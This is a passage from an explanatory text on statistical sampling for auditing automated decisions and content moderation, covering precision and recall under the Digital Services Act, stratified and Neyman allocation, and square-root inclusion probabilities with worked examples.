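In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) apply this reasoning to the EU's reporting duties. The Digital Services Act does not define "accuracy", and they argue that it should mean precision and recall.

Their argument is partly legal. The Act has to balance fundamental rights, and precision and recall each relate to one of them. Wrongly removing a post interferes with freedom of expression, so low precision is a sign of too much removal. Missing a piece of hate speech fails to protect people from discrimination, and low recall shows that this is happening. Platforms also have the freedom to conduct a business, so a reporting duty must not impose disproportionate costs on them, which makes the number of reviews an estimate requires legally as well as statistically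 relevant.

To test plain accuracy, Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million human-labelled news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

A draft of the Commission's templates included only an accuracy rate and an error rate. The final version added precision and recall, as Wei and colleagues had recommended.

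They estimate recall from the same two parts as in the example above. The number of violations caught is the number of removals times the precision, and the number missed is the number of posts left up times the share of those posts that are violations. They call this share the "false negative rate", a term that more often means the share of all violations that the system missed. In the worked example, the share of violations among posts left up is 1%, and the share of all violations missed is 35%.

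The second part takes many reviews. Estimating a share *p* to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence takes about (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − *p*)/*p* reviews with simple random sampling, or roughly 9,500 if 1% of the remaining posts are violations and 96,000 if 0.1% are. Wei and colleagues therefore use a classifier to sort the remaining posts into strata by their predicted chance of being a violation, and have people review a random sample from each. Because the samples are random, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In their simulations, the best designs needed about half as many reviews as simple random sampling, and the worst needed just as many.

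They then tried the method on comments from six Reddit communities in December 2022, looking for personal attacks. They reviewed 400 comments in each and estimated a recall of 9.9% for r/politics and 83.6% for r/legaladvice. These are upper bounds because the records of removed comments were incomplete, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack.

That assumption matters most for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only one removal in ten there concerned a personal attack, the recall would be about 34%. The published 95% interval of 81.4% to 86.0% reflects only the sampling of comments still visible, so it leaves out this uncertainty. Wei and colleagues take the narrow intervals as a sign that Reddit could feasibly report recall every year. The intervals are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a real report would also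 have to estimate how many removals were correct. A platform that keeps its removed posts could make that estimate with a few hundred more reviews.

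## Strata and the division of reviews among them

The auditor in the running example has so far divided 1,000 reviews among the three risk bands without explaining the numbers. The bands are strata, groups that the auditor defines before the draw and samples separately. Every decision belongs to exactly one stratum, and the auditor knows how many decisions each stratum contains.

With the same three bands, 1,000 reviews can give an estimate as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 1,540 decisions, or of fewer than 300, depending on how the reviews are divided among the bands.

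### The stratified estimator

For stratum *h*, let *N*ₕ be the number of decisions, *n*ₕ the number of reviews and *p̂*ₕ the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong. The stratified estimator weights each stratum's error rate by its share of all decisions, *W*ₕ = *N*ₕ/*N*:

*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ*p̂*ₕ

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for a design in which every decision in stratum *h* has the inclusion probability *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ. It is unbiased as long as every stratum gets at least one review. Because the auditor samples the strata independently, their variances add up:

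Var(*p̂*) = Σ *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ)

Here *S*ₕ, the standard deviation of *y*ᵢ within the stratum, is very nearly √[*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)] for an error rate of *p*ₕ. The last factor, the finite-population correction, changes the standard errors below by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the calculations omit it.

Because the auditor fixes the number of reviews in each band, the sample can no longer contain too many high-band decisions by chance, and only variation within bands contributes to this variance.

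### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the decisions. In the running example this means 900, 90 and 10 reviews. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, show that if the strata are large, this reduces the variance of a simple random sample by

Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)² / *n*

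When strata are large, the reduction cannot be negative, so proportional allocation is never worse than simple random sampling. The reduction is zero if all strata have the same error rate. In the example, the variance falls by only about 8%, because 90% of the decisions are in a band whose error rate is close to the overall rate.

Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper contains the allocation that minimises the variance. One way to derive it is to ask where one more review would help most. As Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) note in *TS-Neyman*, an extra review in stratum *h* reduces the variance by

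*W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ − *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/(*n*ₕ + 1) = *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / [*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)]

An auditor who always puts the next review where this reduction is largest ends up with the best possible whole-number allocation. With many reviews, the reductions are equal when *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/*n*ₕ is the same in every stratum, which gives

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ₖ*S*ₖ

where the sum runs over all strata. The variance is then (Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ)²/*n*. If reviews in some strata cost more than in others, the auditor divides each *N*ₕ*S*ₕ by the square root of the cost. A stratum whose files take four times as long to review therefore gets half the reviews it would otherwise get, relative to the others.

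In the running example, the standard deviations are about 0.071, 0.218 and 0.458. Multiplying them by the number of decisions in each band gives 6,348, 1,962 and 458, so Neyman allocation assigns about 724, 224 and 52 reviews.

| Allocation | Low | Middle | High | Standard error, percentage points | Simple random sample of equal precision | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
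| Simple random sample | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.34 | 1,000 | 12 |
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 1,090 | 12 |
| Neyman | 724 | 224 | 52 | 0.28 | 1,540 | 30 |
| Equal | 334 | 333 | 333 | 0.36 | 890 | 118 |
| Over-concentrated | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.64 | 290 | 171 |

Neyman allocation still puts almost three quarters of the reviews into the band where errors are rarest, because that band is so large. The high band's error rate is 60 times the low band's, but its sampling rate is only about 6.5 times as high. When errors are rare, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the error rate, so the best sampling rate rises much more slowly than the error rate.

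### Why finding more errors can give a worse estimate

The over-concentrated allocation finds the most errors but gives the least precise estimate, with about 3.5 times the variance of a simple random sample. About 98% of that variance comes from the 100 reviews in the low band. The high band holds only 1% of the decisions, so misestimating its error rate by 10 percentage points changes the overall estimate by 0.1 points, while misestimating the low band's rate by 1 point changes it by 0.9.

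About 61% of these samples contain no errors from the low band. The estimate is then about 0.75%, and its standard error is also far too small, because a band with no recorded errors appears to have no variation. The auditor would calculate a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points and report an interval of roughly 0.55% to 0.95%, which misses the true rate of 1.2%. With 724 reviews in the low band, fewer than 3% of samples would contain no errors from it.

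Equal allocation is a milder version of the same mistake. In this example, it finds ten times as many errors as a simple random sample but is slightly less precise. Kumar and Raj point out that equal allocation is optimal if *W*ₕ*S*ₕ is the same in every stratum but, unlike proportional allocation, carries no guarantee otherwise.

They tested it on three large datasets by estimating how often a classifier was right. For a collection of about 700,000 news stories, a simple random sample needed 284 labels to reduce the average error of the estimate to one percentage point. Proportional allocation needed 218 and equal allocation only 118. On another dataset, of 450,000 items, equal allocation gave a higher variance than simple random sampling for six of the seven ways of drawing the strata.

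### When the standard deviations are wrong

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which depend on the error rates that the auditor is trying to measure. The auditor has to guess them from an earlier audit, the risk score or a small pilot sample. If *q*ₕ is the share of reviews that stratum *h* actually gets and *q*ₕ* is its share under Neyman allocation, the variance is larger than the minimum by a factor of

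1 + Σ (*q*ₕ − *r*ₕ)² / *q*ₕ

The extra variance depends on the squares of the allocation errors, so small errors add little. An auditor who assigned 600, 300 and 100 reviews would have only 7% more variance than with the best allocation, and a standard error of 0.29 points. But *q*ₕ is also in the denominator, so giving a stratum far too few reviews is much worse than giving it somewhat too many.

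If the risk score understates the low band's error rate by a factor of ten, predicting 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the estimated standard deviation is too low by a factor of only about three. The low band then gets 454 reviews, and the standard error is 0.32 points, still lower than under proportional allocation. If the score understates the rate by a factor of 100, the low band gets 208 reviews and the standard error rises to 0.45 points, well above that of a simple random sample. If the score predicted no errors at all in the low band, Neyman's formula would assign it no reviews, which would bias the estimate.

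Underestimating the error rate is therefore far more dangerous for decisions that look safe than for those in the high band, because the high band is so small.

### Where to draw the boundaries

The three bands in the example came with the risk score. An auditor who has only the scores must choose the boundaries between strata. Ideally, all the decisions within a stratum have a similar chance of being wrong.

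Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published the cumulative square-root rule in 1959, and Kumar and Raj describe it as perhaps the most widely used method for setting the boundaries between strata. The auditor counts the decisions in narrow score intervals of equal width, takes the square root of each count, and adds up the roots from the lowest score to the highest. The auditor then places the boundaries so that they divide this running total into equal parts.

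For example, suppose seven intervals contain 40,000, 14,400, 6,400, 4,900, 3,600, 1,600 and 900 decisions. The square roots are 200, 120, 80, 70, 60, 40 and 30, which add up to 600. For three strata, the boundaries fall where the running total reaches 200 and 400. The first interval forms one stratum, the next two form another, and the last four form the third.

The rule works because a narrow stratum's size is roughly the height of the score distribution times the stratum's width, and the standard deviation of its scores is also proportional to the width. The product of size and standard deviation, *W*ₕ*S*ₕ, is then proportional to the square of the quantity the rule holds constant. This product is therefore similar across strata, and equal allocation comes close to Neyman allocation.

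However, this reasoning concerns the standard deviation of the scores, while an auditor needs the standard deviation of the errors. Kumar and Raj note that the rule works well only if the two quantities are highly correlated. A score on an arbitrary scale may not meet that condition.

Another approach is to cluster the decisions by their predicted chance of error. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, prove that if the predictions are correct, the best strata for proportional allocation minimise the squared distances between the predictions and their stratum's average. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, searches for such strata. According to the proof, the auditor gains nothing by also clustering on other features of the cases, because the predictions already contain all the relevant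 information.

The simplest method sorts the decisions by score and cuts them into strata of equal size. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, argue that this is the safest choice in the worst case, when the auditor doesn't know how reliable the scores are. But equal strata can waste a good score when errors are rare. If the error rate is uniform within each band of the running example, cutting the 100,000 decisions into three equal strata puts the middle and high bands together with over 23,000 low-risk decisions. Even with Neyman allocation, the standard error is 0.32 points instead of 0.28.

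No method of forming strata was best in all of Kumar and Raj's tests. With proportional allocation, equal-width intervals generally did best on the news stories, equal-size strata were marginally better on the dataset of 450,000 items, and k-means was slightly better on a smaller collection of texts.

### How many strata to use

More strata can reduce the variance, but with diminishing returns. If a better score split the low band into two halves with error rates of 0.2% and 0.8%, the standard error under Neyman allocation would fall from 0.277 to 0.267 points. If the halves had the same error rate, the split would not reduce the standard error.

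Adding strata also makes their variances harder to estimate. The auditor needs at least two reviews in a stratum to estimate its variance, and far more to do so reliably when errors are rare. If the auditor estimates the standard deviations from a pilot, each additional stratum uses up pilot reviews. Yu and colleagues prove that, whichever method the auditor uses, the extra variance from not knowing the standard deviations can be of order *k*/*n*² for *k* strata and *n* reviews. The minimum variance falls as 1/*n*, so the extra variance becomes unimportant in a large sample with few strata. With many strata and few reviews, it can cancel the benefit of Neyman allocation.

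Two recommendations on the number of strata seem to conflict because they assume different allocation methods. Fogliato and colleagues recommend many strata for proportional allocation, which doesn't require standard deviations. Kumar and Raj tried between two and ten strata, and found that six or seven generally worked best for Neyman allocation when they used ten labels per stratum for a pilot. Even with proportional allocation, they saw little further change once there were enough strata.

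### A test on 34 image-recognition tasks

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the theoretical gains remain when the standard deviations come from imperfect predictions. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, on 34 tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to identifying types of aircraft. The images already had correct labels, so they could draw many small samples and compare each estimate with the true accuracy.

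They used k-means to group the images into ten strata by their predicted chance of being classified correctly. The predictions came from either CLIP's own confidence scores or those of a larger, generally more accurate version of CLIP. In a third variant, they calibrated the larger model's scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of images with a score of 0.8 are classified correctly.

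The table gives the median variance across the 34 tasks, relative to a simple random sample of the same size.

| Source of the predictions | Proportional | Neyman | Tasks in which Neyman did worse than proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own scores | 0.76 | 0.96 | 26 |
| Scores of a larger model | 0.61 | 0.76 | 26 |
| Calibrated scores of the larger model | 0.61 | 0.54 | 10 |

Proportional allocation was reliable. With strata based on the model's own scores, it typically removed about a quarter of the variance of simple random sampling, and in the worst task it was only 2% worse. Strata based on the image features helped much less, with a median variance 0.96 times that of simple random sampling.

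The benefit of Neyman allocation depended on how well the model's scores were calibrated. With the model's own scores, it gave a higher variance than a simple random sample in 14 of the 34 tasks. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, the model was very confident about many images that it got wrong. The formula therefore assigned too few labels to the stratum with the highest scores, even though accuracy varied considerably within it. On a dataset of car models, high scores did mean few errors, and Neyman allocation saved labels by sampling the highest-scoring stratum lightly.

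In the best cases, Neyman allocation cut the variance to about a ninth for handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the paper claims a tenfold gain, but its detailed results show a fivefold one. But even calibrated scores did not help on several tasks where they could not separate correct classifications from wrong ones.

The calibrated results are also more favourable than an auditor should expect. Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the scores on half of each dataset, using the correct labels, and tested the sampling methods on the other half. An auditor would have to pay for those labels or reuse earlier reviews, which may be a poor guide if the cases have changed. In a test on wildlife photographs that differed from the training data, Neyman allocation generally did worse than proportional allocation and often worse than simple random sampling.

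Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only if the predictions are well calibrated. This is sensible for their tasks, but proportional allocation misses more of the possible variance reduction when errors are rare. In the running example, it reduces the variance by 8%, compared with 35% for Neyman allocation. An auditor who expects few errors therefore has good reason to use some reviews to estimate the standard deviations.

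### Learning the standard deviations during the audit

A small pilot does not reliably estimate each stratum's standard deviation when errors are rare. In such a pilot, the auditor reviews perhaps ten decisions in each stratum, calculates the standard deviations and applies Neyman allocation to the remaining reviews. In the running example, ten reviews in the low band contain no errors about 95% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the band gets no more reviews.

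A simple remedy, used by Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, is to add half an error and half a correct result to each stratum's pilot. After ten reviews without an error, the estimated error rate is 0.5/11, or about 4.5%, and the standard deviation is 0.21, three times the low band's true value. Overestimating the standard deviation is much safer than setting it to zero.

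The best pilot size depends on the total budget. When Kumar and Raj tried pilots of 5, 10 and 20 labels per stratum, the largest helped if the budget was large but hurt if it was small, because it then left too few labels to allocate. They did better by starting with a small pilot and updating the allocation in steps, which reduced the variance by a further 5% to 18%.

At the extreme, the auditor updates the allocation after every review. If the next review always goes where the estimated gain is largest, a stratum with no errors so far may never be reviewed again, even if it contains some. Yu and colleagues found that this greedy method did worst in their simulations. They got better results by adding a safety margin to each stratum's estimated variance. The margin shrinks as reviews accumulate, so strata with few reviews continue to receive more.

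Morikawa and colleagues replace the safety margin with a random draw. Their method, TS-Neyman, keeps a probability distribution for each stratum's variance and repeats three steps:

1. The computer draws one plausible variance for each stratum from its distribution.
2. It calculates how much one more review would reduce the overall variance if the drawn values were true, and assigns the next review to the stratum with the largest reduction.
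3. A person carries out the review, and the computer updates that stratum's distribution.

A stratum with few reviews has a wide distribution for its variance, so the computer sometimes draws a high value and assigns the stratum another review. The distributions narrow as reviews accumulate. Morikawa and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of strata, the allocation converges to Neyman's.

They compared the methods on an artificial population of 100,000 cases in five strata, with error rates from 2% to 35%, and on a real collection of online comments. For the comments, they estimated how often a classifier chose the wrong label, using five equal strata based on the classifier's confidence. The error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident stratum to 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives the mean squared error relative to Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations,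 for budgets between 100 and 2,000 reviews.

| Method | Artificial population | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman allocation | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Greedy updating | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

Values slightly below 1 are probably due to chance, because the simulations had limited repetitions. With 2,000 reviews of online comments, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the lowest-confidence stratum. TS-Neyman gave it 695 on average, and greedy updating gave it 1,506.

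For the online comments, the gain over equal allocation, a much simpler method, was modest. The five strata were the same size, so equal allocation was also proportional allocation, and it was never more than 21% worse than the ideal. The naive adaptive methods performed far worse than proportional allocation ever did, because their pilots were tiny. In a separate test with continuous measurements instead of errors, greedy updating matched the ideal allocation after only ten pilot observations per stratum. Rare errors need far larger pilots, because most reviews give the same result.

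TS-Neyman also assumes that each finding arrives before the computer chooses the next case. Many organisations send out reviews in batches, and Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge that delays and batches could affect early allocations. They also warn that minimising the variance of an overall rate can leave small groups with few reviews, so an auditor who wants to compare groups should set a minimum for each.

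Adaptive allocation can also bias the estimate. Suppose a large stratum has an error rate of 5%, and the auditor adds ten reviews if a pilot of ten finds no errors and 90 if it finds any. Pooling all the reviews gives an average estimate of about 3.8%. The average is too low because the auditor adds many reviews after a high pilot result, which pull the estimate back toward 5%, but only a few after a low one.

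Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by counting the pilot's findings only for the decisions in the pilot. The auditor estimates the number of errors in the rest of the stratum from the second sample alone, then adds the errors found in the pilot. This estimate is unbiased however the pilot affects the later allocation, provided the second sample draws from every stratum that still has unreviewed decisions. In a large stratum, however, the pilot contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Morikawa and colleagues instead pool all reviews and prove that the estimate converges to the true rate as the sample grows, which is a weaker property than design-unbiasedness.

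### Stratifying by a model's stated confidence

Some systems produce no risk score, but a language model can state how confident it is in each answer. Choi and colleagues tested whether this stated confidence is good enough for stratification. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer 8,000 multiple-choice questions and give a probability that each answer was correct. It answered 80.54% correctly. They divided the answers into strata by stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits for each method.

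With 200 reviews, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. The paper gives no figure for simple random sampling, but the usual formula implies about 2.8 points. Compared with simple random sampling, stratifying by stated confidence with proportional allocation therefore reduced the variance by about a fifth, while equal allocation multiplied it by 2.7. Most of the answers were in a few large confidence strata, and equal allocation assigned too many reviews to the small ones.

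Several models stated probabilities that were far too high, and on a second set of questions with images, even the best-calibrated model's average confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy. These errors do not bias the estimate, because the auditor uses the confidence only to form the strata.

Neyman allocation added almost nothing here, even though it used standard deviations that no real auditor would know. This may be partly because errors were common. Strata with error rates of 10% and 40% have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.49, which are not very different. In the running example, the standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.46, so knowing them helps much more.

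## Sampling in proportion to impact or predicted error

Dividing decisions into three bands ignores differences within each band. An auditor who knows a score or a stake for every decision can instead give each decision its own inclusion probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator remains unbiased as long as every probability is known and above zero, so the choice of probabilities affects only the precision of the estimate.

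### Probability proportional to size

One way to set the probabilities is to make them proportional to a size measure, a positive quantity *z*ᵢ that the auditor knows for every decision before the draw. For an expected number of *n* reviews, Chauvet and Gerber (2020), in *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs*, give the formula

πᵢ = *n* × *z*ᵢ / Σ *z*ⱼ

If the size measure is the claim amount, a €2,000 claim is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a €200 claim.

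Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz introduced sampling with probability proportional to size in 1943. They drew with replacement, so the same unit can enter the sample several times. Their estimator divides each drawn value by the unit's probability of selection in a single draw and averages the results. According to Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling*, drawing with replacement tends to give simpler formulas but a larger variance than drawing without replacement, though the difference is small if the sample is a small part of the population.

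Sampling in proportion to size works best when the size measure is nearly proportional to the quantity of interest. If the two were exactly proportional, every sampled value divided by its selection probability would be the same number, and a sample of fixed size would give the total without error. In a survey of this year's sales, for example, last year's sales may be a nearly proportional size measure. In monetary unit sampling, financial auditors use the recorded amount of each item as the size measure.

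But a size measure can be a poor choice for setting selection probabilities. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, called their own method only "sometimes profitable" and looked for the probabilities that minimise variance at a fixed cost.

### Stakes, chance of error and uncertainty

A "risk score" can refer to the stakes of a decision, the chance that the decision is wrong, or the model's uncertainty about the case. Each meaning leads to a different sample. Suppose a platform removes every post that its model gives at least a 90% probability of breaking the rules, and that the model's predictions are accurate.

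| Post | Expected views | Predicted chance that it breaks the rules | Decision | Chance that the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98% | Removed | 2% |
| B | 50,000 | 10% | Left up | 10% |
| C | 200 | 80% | Left up | 80% |
| D | 1,000 | 50% | Left up | 50% |

Post B has the highest stakes. The decision on post C is the most likely to be wrong, because the platform leaves the post up although it probably breaks the rules. The model is most uncertain about post D. Post A has the highest score, but its removal is almost certainly correct, so an auditor who sampled in proportion to the model's score would favour the decision least likely to be wrong.

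Real models can also give wrong answers with high confidence, as in the image-recognition tests by Fogliato and colleagues. An auditor therefore needs past reviews to find out how often decisions with a given score are wrong.

### The square-root rule

The best inclusion probabilities depend on both the stakes and the chance of error. Under Poisson sampling, the estimated total stake attached to wrong decisions has the variance

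Σ *x*ᵢ²*y*ᵢ(1/πᵢ − 1)

The auditor doesn't know *y*ᵢ before the review, but may have a predicted probability *p*ᵢ that decision *i* is wrong. The auditor replaces *y*ᵢ with *p*ᵢ to get the expected variance, then minimises it while keeping the sum of the πᵢ at *n*.

Raising πᵢ slightly reduces the expected variance at a rate of *x*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ/πᵢ². If this rate were higher for one decision than for another, the auditor could lower the variance by shifting some probability from one to the other, at no extra cost. At the minimum, the rate must therefore be the same for all decisions, so πᵢ is proportional to the square root of *x*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ:

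πᵢ = *n* × *x*ᵢ√*p*ᵢ / Σ *x*ⱼ√*p*ⱼ

A decision's inclusion probability quadruples if its stake is four times as large, but only doubles if it is four times as likely to be wrong. For the plain error rate, every *x*ᵢ is 1, so the inclusion probability depends only on the square root. In the table of posts, post B would get the highest probability for an impact-weighted rate and post C for a plain one.

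Survey statistics has a more general version of this rule. *The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling* discusses surveys in which the standard deviation of a unit's value, under the statistician's model, is proportional to its size raised to some power. The best selection probabilities are proportional to size raised to the same power. A power of 1 gives sampling proportional to size, and a power of 0 gives every unit the same chance. For surveys of businesses, the power is usually between ½ and 1, and the statistician Brewer considered ¾ sensible in many cases. For a decision with a small chance *p*ᵢ of being wrong, the standard deviation is close to √*p*ᵢ, which corresponds to a power of ½ with *p*ᵢ as the size.

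The rule applies to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best choice of decisions to review is different if the estimate also uses the predictions.

### Why sampling in proportion to the chance of error gains nothing

When sampling is proportional to the predicted probability of error, a decision that is ten times as likely to be wrong is ten times as likely to enter the sample. If the stakes are equal, the predictions are accurate and no decision is certain to be sampled, this gives exactly the same expected variance as uniform sampling.

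To prove this, let *T* = Σ *p*ᵢ be the expected number of wrong decisions. Under uniform sampling, every πᵢ is *n*/*N*, and the expected variance is

Σ *p*ᵢ(*N*/*n* − 1) = *NT*/*n* − *T*

Under sampling in proportion to the chance of error, πᵢ is *np*ᵢ/*T*, and the expected variance is

Σ *p*ᵢ × *T*/(*np*ᵢ) − *T* = *NT*/*n* − *T*

In the second calculation, *p*ᵢ cancels out, so the sum is *NT*/*n*. The square-root rule gives (Σ √*p*ᵢ)²/*n* − *T*, which is lower unless all decisions have the same chance of error.

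The running example confirms the result. The table shows the average number of reviews in each band under Poisson sampling.

| Inclusion probability | Low | Middle | High | Standard error, percentage points | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.345 | 12 |
| Proportional to the chance of error | 375 | 375 | 250 | 0.345 | 96 |
| Proportional to its square root | 713 | 226 | 61 | 0.280 | 33 |

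Sampling in proportion to the chance of error finds eight times as many errors as uniform sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. The middle and high bands are measured better, but the low band gets less than half as many reviews. Each error found there counts as 240 errors instead of 100, and these errors account for about 90% of the variance. The square-root rule cuts low-band reviews by much less, and its allocation is close to Neyman's, which is 724 reviews in the low band, 224 in the middle and 52 in the high.

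When the stakes differ, sampling in proportion to the stake times the chance of error also gives the same expected variance as sampling in proportion to the stake alone.

This corollary is easy to miss because sampling in proportion to the measured value itself is optimal, as *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) notes. The paper adds that, in practice, an easily computed proxy correlated with the values is sufficient. That advice is too loose for decisions that are either right or wrong, because using the true chance of error directly as the size measure gains nothing, even though it is the best proxy an auditor could have.

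*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) likewise gives the expected loss as the optimal weight for choosing test cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the chance of error, and sampling in proportion to it is no better than uniform sampling, at least when the sample is a small part of the pool. The expected loss is the best weight only if it predicts the loss of each case exactly.

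The square-root rule also appears in research on security screening. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers a population with one offender, where each person has a known prior probability *p*ᵢ of being the offender. Officers select people at random and keep no record of whom they have already checked. If they select each person with probability *q*ᵢ, the average number of checks needed to find the offender is Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ, which has the same form as the variance above.

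Selecting people in proportion to their prior probability takes as many checks on average as selecting them uniformly. Selecting them in proportion to the square root of that probability is optimal. Press explains that proportional screening wastes effort by repeatedly checking the same innocent people. In an audit, nobody has to review a decision twice, so proportional sampling instead wastes effort by reviewing too few decisions that look safe.

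### Decisions that the auditor always reviews

The formula for πᵢ can give values above one when a few decisions are much larger than the rest. Suppose an office wants an impact-weighted error rate and can review 100 of 1,850 refunds, which total €118,000. If all the refunds are equally likely to be wrong, the square-root rule makes each refund's inclusion probability proportional to its amount.

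| Amount of each refund | Number of refunds | First calculation | Second calculation | Final probability | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | 10 | 4.24 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| €800 | 40 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 1 | 40 |
| €20 | 1,800 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 1/36 | 50 |

Chauvet and Gerber describe the standard solution, which is to set any probability above one to one and recalculate the others until none exceeds one:

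1. The first calculation multiplies each amount by 100/118,000. The ten largest refunds get 4.24, so the auditor sets their probability to one.
2. This leaves 90 reviews for refunds worth €68,000. Multiplying by 90/68,000 gives the €800 refunds a value of 1.06, so the auditor reviews all of these too.
3. The remaining 50 reviews go to the €20 refunds, which are worth €36,000 in total. Each has a probability of 20 × 50/36,000, or 1 in 36.

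If the auditor capped the 4.24 at one without recalculating the other probabilities, the sample would contain about 68 refunds on average instead of 100. Drawing 100 times with replacement would also waste draws, because about 42 of them would fall on the ten largest refunds.

In certainty selection, a decision has a selection probability of one, so its design weight is also one and it adds nothing to the variance, since 1/πᵢ − 1 is zero. In the example, the auditor knows exactly how much of the €82,000 in large refunds is wrong, and all the sampling uncertainty comes from the other €36,000. The manual page *PPS Sampling without Replacement* for the statistical software SAS describes options for selecting the largest units with certainty or limiting the size measures instead.

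Once some selection probabilities reach one, sampling in proportion to the chance of error may no longer be exactly as precise as uniform sampling. With 5,000 reviews in the running example, the formula gives the high band a value of 1.25, so the auditor reviews all 1,000 decisions in it. After the recalculation, the standard error is 0.146 percentage points, compared with 0.151 for uniform sampling. The square-root rule still does better, at 0.121 points.

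### When the size measure is unrelated to error

A poor size measure can make the estimate much less precise than one from uniform sampling. Suppose an auditor samples the 100,000 decisions of the running example in proportion to the number of pages in each file, expecting long files to contain more errors. Half the files have one page and half have nine, but the error rate is 1.2% in both groups.

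On average, 900 of the 1,000 reviews then go to long files and 100 to short ones. An error found in a long file counts as about 56 errors, and one in a short file as 500. The estimated error rate is unbiased, but its standard error is 0.58 points, compared with 0.34 for a uniform sample of the same size. A uniform sample of 360 decisions would have been just as precise, so sampling by page count wastes almost two thirds of the reviews.

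For an equal chance of error and a small sampling fraction, the variance grows by a factor of about

(mean of *z*ᵢ) × (mean of 1/*z*ᵢ)

In the example, the factor is 5 × 5/9, or about 2.8. It is never below one, and very small size measures are especially harmful because they raise the second mean. If 99% of decisions have a size measure of 1 and the other 1% have 0.01, the variance almost doubles.

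### One sample cannot be best for both error rates

A sample designed to estimate the impact-weighted error rate has the same weakness when the auditor uses it to estimate the plain error rate, because a decision's impact may have little to do with its chance of being wrong. Suppose an office decides 99,000 claims for €100 each and 1,000 claims for €10,000 each. It gets 1.2% of each kind wrong and can review 1,000 claims in total.

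| Design | Small claims reviewed | Large claims reviewed | Standard error of the error rate | Standard error of the impact-weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 990 | 10 | 0.34 | 1.74 |
| Proportional to the amount | 498 | 502 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Compromise | 688 | 312 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The standard errors are in percentage points. Uniform sampling is best for the plain rate, and sampling in proportion to the amount is best for the impact-weighted rate. Both estimates use the same πᵢ, so no set of probabilities can minimize the variance of both unless all stakes are equal.

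The compromise minimises the sum of the two variances, which makes πᵢ proportional to √[*p*ᵢ(1 + (*x*ᵢ/*x̄*)²)], where *x̄* is the average stake. It estimates the impact-weighted rate almost as precisely as the best design for that rate, but loses some precision on the plain rate. An auditor who cares more about one rate can give its variance more weight in the sum.

*Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, calls this conflict a major problem that generally prevents surveys with several purposes from using unequal probabilities. It recommends stratification instead because, it claims, stratification always improves accuracy. The running example showed that this is not true of every allocation. For the two rates here, a compromise seems reasonable.

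### Sampling videos by classifier score at Google

YouTube uses the square-root rule to estimate how common videos that violate its policies are. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), a post on a blog by Google data scientists, explains that uniform samples contain too few violations, and often none of the rarer kinds.

A classifier gives every video a score, and the chance of selection is proportional to the video's weight times the square root of the violation rate at that score. The weight is equal for all videos when measuring the share of uploads that break the rules, and proportional to views when measuring the share of views that go to those videos. This is the formula *x*ᵢ√*p*ᵢ with violations in place of wrong decisions. Violations and wrong decisions are the same if the frame contains only videos that the platform left up.

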